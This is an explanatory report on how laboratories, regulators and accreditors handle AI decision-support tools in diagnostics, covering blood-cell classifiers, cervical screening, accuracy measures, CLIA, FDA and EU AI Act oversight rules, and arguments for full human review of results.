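# Safety-by-design and human-in-the-loop review in AI for laboratory diagnostics

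## Laboratory testing, decision-support AI and the people who use it

Medical laboratories test blood, urine, tissue and other specimens and report the results to the clinicians who ordered them. Automated instruments already do much of this work. Since the 1990s developers have been adding machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such software counts as decision-support AI when it proposes a classification, flag or interpretation that a professional can use to reach a result. It is still a minority practice. *Lights and shadows of artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine* (Lippi and Plebani, 2025) cites a European survey in which about 25 percent of laboratories reported active AI projects.

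Safety-by-design means controlling foreseeable hazards through how an AI tool is built, tested and limited, before relying on warnings or the user's vigilance. Human-in-the-loop means that a qualified person must act on the AI's output before it becomes a reported result.

### One blood sample, from order to report

When a doctor orders a complete blood count with a differential (a count of the white blood cells by type), everything before the measurement is the preanalytical phase. Someone draws the blood, labels the tube and sends it to the laboratory, where staff or a machine check that the sample is fit to test. Dodig, Čepelak and Dodig (2024), in *Are we ready to integrate advanced artificial intelligence models in clinical laboratory?*, list barcode checks and clot detection among the tasks that learning algorithms can take on in this phase.

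In the analytical phase, an analyser counts the cells and sorts the white ones by their physical properties. If the pattern looks abnormal, the analyser flags the sample, for instance for possible blasts, which are immature cells that normally stay in the bone marrow and can be a sign of leukaemia. Laboratories handle flagged samples differently. *Real-World Evaluation of the Sysmex XN-9100 WDF–WPC Workflow* (2026) describes a workflow in which samples flagged for blasts or abnormal lymphocytes automatically go through a second measuring channel. If the second channel also flags the sample, a digital imaging analyser photographs 200 white cells from a smear (blood spread thin on a glass slide and stained), and a haematologist reviews the images.

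A technologist is the trained professional who runs tests, examines specimens and verifies results. In a manual differential, the technologist counts the cells on a blood smear by type. AI's role in the analytical phase is most visible here, because a classifier can sort photographs of the cells before the technologist opens them.

Some smears then go to a pathologist, a physician who diagnoses disease from cells and tissue. Brown, Simonds and Mosse (2026), in *Improving laboratory criteria to reduce unnecessary peripheral blood smear reviews by pathologists*, studied this step at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The technologist there fills in a form with an interpretation and a reason for the referral, such as more than 1 percent blasts. Between December 2023 and June 2025, pathologists reviewed 1,782 smears, about 3.9 percent of the manual differentials that a flag had triggered and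 0.18 percent of all blood counts. These figures imply that roughly one count in twenty led to a manual differential after a flag.

The pathologists changed or added to the technologist's reading in 11 percent of these reviews, and in 6 percent the change probably mattered to the patient's care. They left the reading as it was in all 310 reviews triggered by a high or low platelet count, but changed it in 77 percent of those requested because a technologist was unsure how to classify a cell. A technologist's doubt was a far better trigger than a numerical cut-off, and a tool that takes over part of this sorting needs some equivalent of that doubt. The pathologists could see the technologist's interpretation, so the two readings were not independent, and Brown and colleagues could not count the abnormal smears that technologists never referred.

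In the postanalytical phase, which follows the measurement, the laboratory checks, interprets and releases the result. Giesriegl, Mrazek and Cadamuro (2025) suggest in *How laboratory medicine will change in the near future* that software can compare a result with the patient's earlier ones to catch a mix-up of tubes, or highlight an implausible value. A blood count with no flag may go through autoverification, in which software releases a result without individual human review if it passes rules the laboratory has set and tested.

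### Who may release what

US federal rules make testing personnel responsible for reporting results from the tests that the laboratory director authorises each of them to perform. This wording appears for moderate-complexity tests in *§ 493.1425 Standard; Testing personnel responsibilities* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, and for high-complexity tests in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 493.1495 Standard; Testing personnel responsibilities* (2010). Job titles vary, and CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), the US handbook for laboratory inspectors, mentions clinical laboratory scientists, medical laboratory scientists and medical technologists. All are technologists in the sense used here.

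Some results cannot be reported without a pathologist. Pathologists make the diagnosis on a biopsy. A New York State standard from the Wadsworth Center (2016), the state's public health laboratory, requires a pathologist to confirm every cervical slide that a first reader has interpreted as reactive, atypical or worse. The rule for blood smears is looser in at least one American hospital group. Beaumont Hospitals' *Criteria For Review of Peripheral Blood and Body Fluid Smears* (2024) states that review should not delay reporting unless the identification of a cell is in question, so a technologist's differential can reach the ward before a pathologist has seen the slide.

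The laboratory director is responsible for every result but rarely handles one directly. Under eCFR's *§ 493.1445 Standard; Laboratory director responsibilities*, a director may run up to five laboratories and need visit each only about twice a year, but remains responsible for any duty they delegate. The director must also specify in writing what each person may do, and whether a supervisor or the director must review results before they are reported. When a laboratory adopts an AI tool, these written instructions largely determine who checks its output in practice.

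### The main kinds of tool

Blood-cell classifiers photograph the cells on a smear and sort the pictures by type. Kim, Hur and colleagues (2025) report in *Real-World Application of Digital Morphology Analyzers* that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared them only as a "pre-classifier", meaning a skilled operator makes the final classification of every cell. The classifiers do well on common mature cells but less well on rare or misshapen ones. In one malaria case, microscopy found parasites in 6.3 percent of the red cells, but the classifier's first run found none.

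A cervical slide can carry tens of thousands of cells, of which only a handful may be abnormal. Screening software scans the whole slide and picks out the cells or fields of view most likely to show an abnormality. A cytotechnologist, a technologist who specialises in cells, examines those and can go back to the rest of the slide.

In microbiology, culture-plate readers photograph the plates on which a laboratory grows bacteria from a specimen. They separate plates with no growth from plates with colonies, and some also suggest which organism the colonies resemble. The technologist then decides which colonies to test further.

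Tissue-image analysis applies the same idea to scanned biopsy slides. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) discusses COBIx, a tool for large-bowel biopsies. COBIx classes each slide as normal or assigns it to one of four abnormal classes, according to urgency and whether the change is neoplastic (a tumour or a precursor of one).

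Release rules are the simplest of these tools and among the most widely used. Many are if-then rules that involve no machine learning. For example, a rule may hold a result if the analyser raised a flag or if the value has changed too much since last week. Release rules are relevant here because laboratories already use them to send out results that no one has looked at.

Language models can draft the interpretive comment that goes with a set of results, for a laboratory physician to correct. Giesriegl and colleagues thought that commercial models such as ChatGPT could not interpret laboratory and clinical data together, mainly because they failed to account for context. They were reviewing the general-purpose models of early 2025, and they expected models trained specifically for medicine to follow soon.

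### Why the two principles are separate

Safety-by-design concerns the tool and its limits, and human-in-the-loop concerns who acts on the output. A tool can satisfy either without the other.

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, gives an example from bone marrow, where the share of plasma cells (antibody-producing white cells) helps to decide whether a patient has the cancer multiple myeloma. A classifier rates a borderline cell 52 percent likely to be a plasma cell and 48 percent likely to be a precursor B cell. If the screen shows only "plasma cell" and a technologist clicks to confirm, a human is in the loop, but the design has hidden the near-even probabilities that would have prompted a second look. The choice of which cells to display can also undermine review, because a technologist cannot correct for a cell that is not on the screen. Kim and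 colleagues note that digital analysers may fail to select abnormal cells at the feathered end of a smear, and that with very low white counts one analyser captured 8 cells per slide where manual counting found 16.

Conversely, a tool can have careful limits but no reviewer. Jia and colleagues propose this for COBIx. A quality check first removes slides that are out of focus or contain the wrong tissue. The software could then issue a normal report without anyone reading the slide, provided that its confidence is high and the doctor who took the biopsy also saw a normal bowel. The scheme depends on calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, nine in ten of the slides it scores at 0.9 should be correct. These limits are design measures, and whether they are tight enough is open to argument.

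Some measures serve both safety-by-design and human-in-the-loop review. Gitau recommends that the interface show confidence levels, require documented confirmation and make disagreement easy. These design features are meant to keep the reviewer active.

### Three workflows

In a sequential workflow, a person reads the specimen first, then sees the AI's output and decides the result. They can compare that output with their own judgment, but the laboratory saves no time on the first reading.

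In a concurrent workflow, the user sees the software's output from the start. Blood-cell classifiers normally work this way, showing the technologist cells already sorted into groups. This is quicker, but it leaves more room for automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without adequate checking or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Concurrent review also affects research. In *Beyond Analytical Agreement*, a comparison of two makers' blood analysers, the expert whose reading served as the reference standard could see the instruments' flags, as in the laboratory's routine work. Agreement between the expert and the flags is therefore weaker evidence than it would be from a blinded reading.

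In the remaining workflow, a person sees only selected cases. The system releases some results itself and refers the others to a person, often through abstention, in which the model gives no classification when its confidence is low. *CytoDINO* (2025), a bone-marrow cell classifier, reached 99.5 percent accuracy on the 67 percent of samples where its confidence was high, leaving the rest to experts. At that rate, three or four of every thousand samples would be mislabeled without an expert seeing them. *CytoDINO* calls this "human-in-the-loop". Under the stricter definition above, only the third that experts review qualifies, so the whole arrangement is better called selective review. Either of the other two workflows is full review if a qualified person confirms or corrects the output for every specimen.

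### Reading an accuracy claim

Three measures recur in studies of these tools. The counts below are invented for illustration: 1,000 blood smears, of which 50 contain abnormal cells.

| | Abnormal cells present | No abnormal cells | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the smear | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Tool does not flag it | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal smears that the tool flags, here 45 of 50, or 90 percent. Specificity is the share of normal smears that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, also 90 percent. Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged smears that are normal, here 855 of 860, or 99.4 percent.

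Negative predictive value matters most under selective review, because no person would see the 860 unflagged smears, and the five abnormal ones among them would be reported as normal. It can also make a poor tool look good when disease is rare. Software that never flagged anything would have a negative predictive value of 95 percent on these smears, with a sensitivity of zero. If 300 of the 1,000 smears were abnormal, the original tool's negative predictive value would drop to about 95.5 percent, even with the same sensitivity and specificity. Gitau points out that overall accuracy misleads in the same way for marrow samples in which plasma cells may be only 1 to 15 percent of the total. All of these figures also assume that the smears were correctly labelled as normal or abnormal. An expert assigned those labels, and experts disagree on borderline cells.

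### Where the safeguard should lie

One view is that a qualified person should confirm or correct the AI's output for every specimen, because the AI will make some errors that no one foresaw and someone has to answer for the result. Another is that the system should release the results it can handle reliably and send uncertain or abnormal ones to a person, because expert attention is scarce and most useful for those cases. A third view is that the main safeguard should be the design of the tool and the laboratory's quality system, because reviewers' vigilance varies too much to rely on.

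They differ on three questions: whether reviewers catch the AI's errors, how much time and money review takes and saves, and how years of AI-assisted work affect the skills and authority of the laboratory staff who would have to do the reviewing.

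## What regulators and accreditors require of laboratory AI and its reviewers

Two bodies of law apply when a laboratory uses AI on patients' specimens. Product law covers the tool and places most duties on the developer, while laboratory law covers the testing and places most duties on the laboratory and its director. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces product law, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces the laboratory rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA).

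US and EU law both deal with the human reviewer mostly by placing duties on the developer, who must make review possible, and the laboratory, which must find someone competent to do it. Neither has a general rule that a person must look at every result an AI tool helped produce.

### When decision-support software is a medical device

Since December 2016 US law has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document of 29 January, sets out how the agency reads that exemption. The guidance itself binds nobody, but its four criteria come from the statute, and software must meet all of them:

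1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (an instrument or kit for testing specimens), or a pattern or signal from other measuring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a finished test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
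4. It enables that professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Only the last criterion concerns human review, and meeting it does not make up for failing another. A blood-cell classifier is still a device even if a technologist confirms every output, because it analyses a medical image, a term in which the FDA includes images acquired for pathology. The FDA gives a similar example of software that counts cells and reviews their shape on digital slides to identify patients with low white cell counts. It considers that this software fails three of the four criteria because it analyses an image, does not work from medical information in the statute's sense, and gives a specific diagnostic output.

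The same distinction applies to blood chemistry. Software that turns an instrument's electrochemical response into a potassium level is a device. Once the potassium level is in the patient's record, it is medical information, and other software that meets the remaining criteria can use it without becoming a device.

Of the tools described earlier, cell classifiers, cervical screening software, culture-plate readers and tissue-image analysis all work from images and therefore fall under device regulation. A language model that drafts a comment from finished results is more likely to avoid it. The nearest example in the guidance is software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a proposed summary for a radiology or pathology report, including a diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for this software where only one recommendation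 is clinically appropriate and a professional reviews, revises and finalises the text. The agency would regulate the same software if it also read the image.

The FDA oversees software that is classed as a device, but how a laboratory should review the output depends more on the use for which the FDA cleared the product than on its device status. The agency cleared digital blood-cell analysers only as pre-classifiers, so a laboratory that dropped the operator's final decision would be using them outside their clearance.

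The FDA counts technologists as health care professionals if a state, territory or other governing body has licensed, registered or certified them, so those technologists can serve as the independent reviewer that the exemption requires. But most US states do not license laboratory staff, and the guidance does not specify whether certification by a private professional board is enough.

### What a reviewer needs in order to judge independently

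The FDA recommends that developers who want the exemption use the software or its labelling to name the intended users and patients, identify the inputs, and explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm. The explanation should cover the data they used and the results of clinical studies, so that a professional can judge whether the tool suits their patients. For each patient, the software should also show what is unknown, such as a missing or corrupted input value. The agency warns against information overload and suggests putting the facts most relevant to the decision first.

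In one example, a tool suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, its labelling describes its purpose, users and outputs, and the decision is not urgent. The FDA would still regulate it as a device, because the professional who makes the decision cannot tell which information the tool took from the record, whether the developer kept the training and validation data separate, or which variables drove the recommendation.

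An image classifier is a device, and these recommendations do not bind its maker, but they are still a useful standard for judging it. The marrow classifier in Gitau's example hid its near-even probabilities, so it would fall well short of showing the reviewer what is unknown about the individual patient.

According to the FDA, automation bias grows when a decision is urgent, because the user has less time to consider other information. The agency therefore does not accept that a professional can independently review software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions. Flagging possible acute leukaemia on a night shift could be such a decision.

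The guidance cites only one 2004 aerospace conference paper for its point about urgency, which is weak evidence for laboratories. It also covers the urgency of the decision but contains little about the pace of the work. A technologist with a backlog may have only seconds for each cell image even when no patient's case is urgent.

### What CLIA asks of directors, verification and competency

CLIA's main regulations, which date from 1992, make the laboratory director responsible for delegated work and require checks on each new test. For a test the FDA has cleared or approved, these checks are called local verification. Before reporting patient results, the laboratory must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of values it can report. It must also check that the manufacturer's reference intervals, the values expected in healthy people, suit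 its own patients.

The College of American Pathologists (CAP) accredits more than 8,300 laboratories, and CMS accepts its accreditation as evidence that a laboratory meets CLIA. In a letter to the US health department, CAP (2026) wrote that CLIA requires pathologists, as laboratory directors, to assess AI systems before use and verify how they perform locally. CLIA also allows suitably certified scientists with doctorates to direct laboratories, so this duty can also fall to them.

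CAP also points to calibration verification, which CLIA requires every six months, as a safeguard for AI. Staff test samples of known value to check that an instrument still reads correctly across its range, which is unrelated to calibrating a model's confidence. The check suits a potassium analyser but fits a cell classifier poorly, because a list of cell types has no range of values to test. CAP also describes twice-yearly proficiency testing, in which an outside body sends the laboratory specimens to analyse. This looks more useful for catching drift in a classifier, although it would catch only a change large enough to show in a small set of specimens.

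CLIA's competency rules require supervisors to assess everyone who performs tests at least twice in their first year and annually after that. Supervisors watch people work, review their records, give them problems to solve and have them analyse specimens whose results are already known. A laboratory could use those specimens to check whether a technologist corrects a wrong AI suggestion, but CLIA does not require this.

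A laboratory that builds its own classifier, or modifies a cleared one, must establish the tool's performance itself because it has no manufacturer's figures to match. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to regulate laboratory-developed tests as devices. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025, and the agency withdrew it that September. CLIA is therefore the main federal control on tests that a laboratory both designs and runs. It is less clear how far the ruling protects AI software inside such a test from FDA regulation, since the case was about testing services and the FDA still treats image-analysis software as a device.

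Representative Neal Dunn's bill in Congress, H.R. 8890, the Enhancing CLIA Act of 2026, became public in June and was not yet law in July. According to a comparison that the blog Discoveries in Health Policy labels as AI-written (*CMS RFI*, 2026), the bill would place laboratory-developed tests under CLIA and outside the FDA's device law. It would expressly cover patient-specific digital laboratory data and software that another organisation runs. Laboratories would have to show reasonable assurance that their tests are valid and report serious test errors.

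### What CMS asked in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 CMS and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published a request for information, CMS-3485-NC, on how to update the CLIA regulations. Comments closed on 14 September. The request does not change any rules, but its questions show where the agencies think the 1992 framework may have gaps.

Some of the agencies' questions concern AI in the postanalytical phase, which follows the measurement. CMS wrote that it had received several inquiries about which activities in this phase count as part of testing. According to Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026), the agencies ask what part software plays in interpreting "histopathology slides or results". They also ask how laboratories verify image quality, AI tools, computers and monitors, and whether CLIA should address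 cloud analytics and automation in high-complexity testing.

The question about monitors and image quality extends verification beyond the algorithm. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory advice to AI developers, notes that a developer may measure a model's sensitivity and specificity assuming that someone else controls the images and screens. If nobody does, an accurate model can still give a laboratory poor results.

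Other questions concern what CMS calls data-only facilities. Suppose a hospital laboratory stains and scans a slide, keeps the specimen, and sends the image to a company that runs an algorithm on its own servers and returns a risk score. CLIA defines a laboratory by its examination of materials derived from the human body, so the company's status depends on whether an image of tissue counts as such a material. If it does, the company may need a CLIA certificate, with its own director and competency checks. If not, the hospital laboratory may have to answer for software that it neither runs nor controls.

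In 2022 a workgroup of CLIA's federal advisory committee took the view that images and data can be materials derived from the human body. It supported CLIA oversight of sites that analyse or interpret them for patient care (National Law Review, 2026). The workgroup also separated static models, whose parameters stay fixed, from adaptive ones, which keep learning. It thought a laboratory could use a static model under existing rules by validating it and revalidating it after any material change. An adaptive model might need continuing revalidation or its own quality-control requirements, because it may have changed since the laboratory tested it.

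CMS took a different position in payment rules it proposed the same month, describing algorithm-only analysis of laboratory data as work that needs no CLIA laboratory, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *Revisited* (2026). The Association for Diagnostics & Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) objected that CMS should first specify how it would regulate such facilities. The objection seems right as far as it goes, because CMS was asking whether these companies need certificates while proposing to pay on the assumption that they do not.

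The College of American Pathologists summarised its reply to the request in *CLIA’s future is on the table. See our recommendations* (2026). It wants CLIA to stay neutral about technology, considers pathologists' oversight of laboratory AI essential, and holds that an AI system cannot make a medical diagnosis. It also argues that a laboratory cannot properly validate or monitor a tool if the developer withholds essential information as proprietary. This last point applies whoever does the reviewing. The emphasis on pathologists is unsurprising from a pathologists' organisation, and it leaves open what authority a technologist should have over an AI result that no pathologist sees.

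CMS is also reconsidering where reviewers can work. During the pandemic it let staff examine digital images remotely under the main laboratory's certificate, and it has kept that allowance for most types of testing. According to the podcast *Essential Checklist Updates for Laboratory Accreditation*, CMS announced that the allowance would end for digital cytology images in March 2026 and that remote sites would then need their own certificates. In its July request, CMS separately asks whether supervisors may observe staff by video for the competency assessment.

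### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

In the European Union, laboratory AI comes under the in vitro diagnostics regulation (IVDR) and, in time, the AI Act. The IVDR sorts products by risk, from class A (lowest) to class D (highest). Software for screening, diagnosing or staging cancer is normally in class C. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess products in class B and above before sale. IVDR software that needs this assessment is therefore also a high-risk system under the AI Act. One assessment can cover both laws, and the developer can combine the paperwork.

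The IVDR requires a form of safety-by-design. Developers must first reduce risks through safe design and manufacture, then add protective measures such as alarms where risks remain, and only then turn to warnings and user training. A developer who knows that a classifier misses a rare cell type should therefore try to fix the model, or make it abstain, before adding a warning to the manual.

Article 14 of the AI Act adds human oversight. The developer must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Some of these measures the developer builds in. Others the developer specifies for the laboratory to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

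- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. With a cell classifier, that would include knowing which rare cells it handles badly.
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name and associates especially with systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions.
- interpret the output correctly, using whatever tools are available, such as a display of confidence.
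- decide in a particular case not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- intervene or stop it safely. In a laboratory this could mean switching off automatic release and sending every specimen to a technologist.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require human review of every case. A laboratory that reviews only uncertain cases could comply if its staff can monitor the rest, override the system and stop it. The article also sets no test of whether reviewers catch errors in practice. It requires that reviewers be helped to remain aware of automation bias, but a technologist who is fully aware of it can still accept a wrong label.

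Article 26 covers the laboratory, which the Act calls a deployer. The laboratory must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the developer if it finds a serious risk. Authority is the easiest of these requirements to neglect. A technologist who needs a supervisor's permission to overrule the software has less authority than the article seems to intend.

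None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, delayed them until 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already need outside assessment under EU product law, including IVDR software. Most tools on the market before then will come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. In December 2025, the European Commission separately proposed revising the device regulations so that the Act's high-risk requirements would not apply directly to medical and in vitro devices. Until 2028, the IVDR is the main EU law on how developers design these tools.

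### Who is liable for a wrong result

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient injured by defective software can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by an update under its control. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on the manufacturer's liability for the change. This could matter to a laboratory that retrains a commercial classifier on its own slides. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the injury.

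Under one provision, a manufacturer's liability to the patient stays the same even if someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm. If a defective classifier labels blasts as normal cells and a technologist confirms the label, the developer still owes the patient full compensation, although national law may let the developer recover a share from the laboratory. The patient can also sue the laboratory, usually under national rules on negligence.

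US law is less settled. In its letter to the health department, CAP says uncertainty about liability is a barrier to adoption and argues that developers should share liability with physicians because developers know how their tools work. It is especially concerned about adaptive systems whose behaviour changes after the laboratory has validated them. CAP also asks the government to repeal a rule that holds physicians accountable for discrimination caused by decision-support tools, arguing that vendors are better able to detect it. CAP's members would benefit from both changes, but its argument is reasonable for defects in training data that a laboratory cannot inspect. The argument is weaker for errors that local verification should have caught.

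### WHO's principle and accreditation standards

The first of six principles in the World Health Organization's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2021) is human autonomy, which means that people should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions. The guidance is not legally binding and does not specify who in a laboratory should hold that control, or whether they must exercise it for every specimen.

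ISO 15189, the international standard used to accredit medical laboratories, was last revised in 2022 and has no separate requirements for AI. Its general requirements still apply, so the laboratory must manage risks to patients, verify methods before use, assess staff competence, and have authorised people review results before release. The standard also permits autoverification, provided the laboratory approves the criteria, tests them before use and after changes to the system, and can suspend the automation quickly.

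CAP's accreditation checklists explicitly cover AI. CAP told the health department that the checklists require the laboratory director to ensure that staff have validated or verified new methods, including machine-learning algorithms, before using them on patients. CAP also says laboratories should monitor AI at least as often as conventional tests and have procedures for correcting drift.

CAP (2025) released the 2025 edition of its checklists on 10 December. *2025 checklist* (Newitt, 2026) describes a new requirement, GEN.20315, for laboratories to identify, control and monitor risks prospectively. CAP intends laboratories to start developing this process when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow. Before installing an AI tool, a laboratory would have to ask how a wrong classification could reach a patient and what would stop it. The *Revisited* post from Discoveries in Health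 Policy describes two further items, GEN.50630 on validating digital pathology systems and GEN.52860 on including them in quality management. The blog credits most of that material to ChatGPT, so a laboratory should confirm the wording in the checklist itself.

### Who must do what

The EU column includes AI Act duties that apply to IVDR software from 2 August 2028.

| | United States | European Union | Accreditation standards |
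|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Meets FDA device requirements if the software analyses images or instrument signals, even when a professional reviews the output | Reduces risk by design before relying on warnings (IVDR). Builds in the means to understand, override and stop the system (AI Act). Compensates patients for harm from defects | No direct duties. CAP wants developers to disclose the information laboratories need for validation |
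| Laboratory | Verifies performance locally, assesses staff competence and specifies who may report which results (CLIA) | Follows the instructions, monitors the system, keeps logs and gives reviewers training, authority and support (AI Act) | Manages risk prospectively, verifies or validates the tool before use, watches for drift, and tests and can suspend automated release |
| Reviewer | Reports only the tests the director has authorised, and makes the final classification where the device's clearance depends on it | Must be competent and free to overrule the output. The AI Act places the related duties on the developer and laboratory | Needs the laboratory's authorisation to review and release results |

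## The case for having a qualified person confirm every result

Supporters of full review want it even for tools that are accurate on average. Accuracy is measured on a set of test images, but the technologist has to report on one patient, whose cells may be borderline, rare or hard to interpret without the medical history. Somebody also has to be accountable for the report.

### Borderline cells have no settled label

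Gitau develops this argument using the plasma-cell classifier described earlier. Under the World Health Organization's 2022 criteria, a diagnosis of multiple myeloma requires at least 10 percent clonal plasma cells (those descended from a single cell). Suppose a technologist counts 200 marrow cells, of which 18 are clearly plasma cells and another 4 might be. The share is 9 percent without those four and 11 percent with them. Doctors use other evidence too, but the four doubtful cells determine whether the patient meets this threshold.

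Gitau argues that when two haematologists disagree about such a cell, neither is simply wrong, because each applies a slightly different version of a standard that the profession has never fully written down.

The disagreement then disappears from the data that developers use to train and test a classifier. If one expert labels the cells, the model learns that expert's habits. If five experts vote and three call a cell a plasma cell, the training set records "plasma cell", just as if all five had agreed. Merging data from several hospitals mixes their local conventions without recording which convention each label followed. A model's 94 percent score against such labels measures how often it agrees with a particular consensus, which is weaker evidence than a measure of how often it is right. Gitau would prefer developers to record the disagreement, for instance by labeling that split vote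 as 60 percent plasma cell, and to publish how far their experts agreed.

Gitau presents no new data and cites a study of breast biopsies as evidence that experts disagree. The argument therefore does not establish how often experts disagree about marrow smears by enough to change a diagnosis.

Even if experts disagree, the technologist who confirms a result can contribute more than another opinion, because a technologist who is unsure can count more cells, ask a colleague or wait for another test. The Vanderbilt referrals showed how informative a technologist's doubt can be.

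The reason for having a person check every cell, and not just the borderline ones, is less clear. Gitau also favours abstention, which works only if the model can identify the doubtful cells. Gitau notes that neural networks tend to be overconfident, and majority voting removes the examples of doubt that a model might have learned from. Full review includes the borderline cells that the model wrongly classifies with high confidence. This argument would be weaker if a developer trained a model on the split votes and showed that its confidence was well calibrated.

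### Rare cells, context and a named person

An average score can also hide a complete failure on one type of cell. Gitau gives the example of the plasmablast-like cell of aggressive myeloma, which a model may misclassify while doing well on ordinary plasma cells. The same problem occurred in the malaria case, where a classifier found no parasites. A technologist who has seen the rare form, or who notices that a cell looks wrong, can catch it even if it was missing from the training data.

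A patient's history can change how a cell should be interpreted. At PA Labs in Indianapolis, cytotechnologists check the menstrual history, the specimen type and any high-risk history before they read a cervical slide. Together with checks on names and dates, this takes about a minute per slide. Technologists rarely know a patient as well as the treating doctor does, so the value of checking the history depends on how much information comes with the specimen.

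Full review also links each result to a named person. *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities* (1992), in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires cytotechnologists to document their interpretation of every case they examine, as well as the number of slides they examine and hours they work each day. If a result proves wrong, the laboratory can find out who read the slide and how busy they were. Gitau accepts that this does not settle who is to blame when a clinician confirms an overconfident prediction, because the developer and the institution may share responsibility.

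The public seems to want a person involved. *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* (Lewis, Groarke and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2022 survey of 1,518 UK residents. About 97 percent supported a pathologist making a diagnosis with AI assistance, while 60 percent did not support AI alone diagnosing or ruling out cancer. Fewer than a quarter had been even somewhat aware that such AI was in development, and opinions may have changed since. The survey also asked about pathologists and cancer, so it provides little evidence on whether a technologist should confirm every routine blood count.

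### Reviewing a blood-cell classifier's output

The CellaVision DC-1 is a small analyser that the FDA cleared through its 510(k) route, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, a trained operator "identifies and verifies the suggested classification of each cell according to type". The work goes as follows:

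1. A cell counter flags a blood sample as abnormal, and the laboratory makes and stains a smear.
2. The operator enters the order number or scans a barcode, then loads the slide.
3. The analyser finds an area where the cells lie in a single layer, photographs the white cells there (normally 100) and takes an overview image of the red cells.
4. A neural network proposes a type for each white cell and grades the appearance of the red cells.
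5. The operator opens the order, at the analyser or remotely, and accepts or changes the type of each white cell, with reference pictures for comparison. The operator also confirms or changes the red-cell grades and counts platelets in the overview image by eye.
6. The operator signs the order, and the system sends the result to the laboratory's computer. The software blocks the signature until the operator has verified every white cell.

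Checking each cell matters because each one is a percentage point of a 100-cell count. If a smear yields two blasts and the technologist accepts a wrong label on one, the blast count falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, below Vanderbilt's threshold for referral to a pathologist.

The FDA's evidence reflects the same division of labour between software and operator. A test of whether white-cell results were consistent across three sites used operator-verified counts for its main analysis and the software's own counts for a secondary one. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry similarly describes bone-marrow analysers as devices that help operators identify and classify each cell, so a commercial version of Gitau's classifier would probably work under the same arrangement.

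Full review in this setting covers every smear that reaches the analyser. Most blood counts never reach it, and laboratories release many of those by autoverification.

AI systems are giving technologists more suggestions to confirm. In June 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a new version of the Scopio X100, another blood-smear reader. According to a summary by Innolitics, the update adds suggested grades for red-cell shape and warnings of clumped platelets but doesn't otherwise change the user's workflow. Technologists will need more time per smear to check these additions as carefully as the rest.

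### Assisted cervical screening

A cytotechnologist using the ThinPrep Imaging System confirms a result for every slide but does not examine every slide in full. According to Hologic's *Operation Summary and Clinical Information* (2021), an image processor scans the slide for features such as dark nuclei and stores the positions of 22 fields of view. The cytotechnologist then puts the glass slide on a motorised microscope and presses a key to move from one field to the next.

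If all 22 fields look normal, the cytotechnologist can report the slide as negative after seeing about 18 percent of its fields. If any field contains an abnormality, the cytotechnologist marks it and the microscope guides them through the whole slide, about 120 fields. People must also read the slides that the processor cannot, which made up 7.1 percent of slides in Hologic's trial, most often because of air bubbles.

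In the trial, cytotechnologists at four US laboratories read slides from 9,550 women without the imager, then again with it 48 days later. A panel of pathologists settled disagreements. Sensitivity for atypical cells or worse rose from 75.6 to 82.0 percent. For high-grade lesions and cancer it rose from 74.1 to 79.9 percent, but that difference could be due to chance. Faison (2012) explains that screeners in trials of these devices could not look outside the selected fields, because that would have made the device seem better than it was. In ordinary work they can, so routine accuracy may be somewhat higher at the same pace.

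A smaller test used 33 slides from patients with cancer or suspicious glandular cells. On every slide, the imager included abnormal cells in the 22 fields, and the cytotechnologist recognised enough of them to trigger a full reading. Because the test used only 33 slides, its result is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9 percent.

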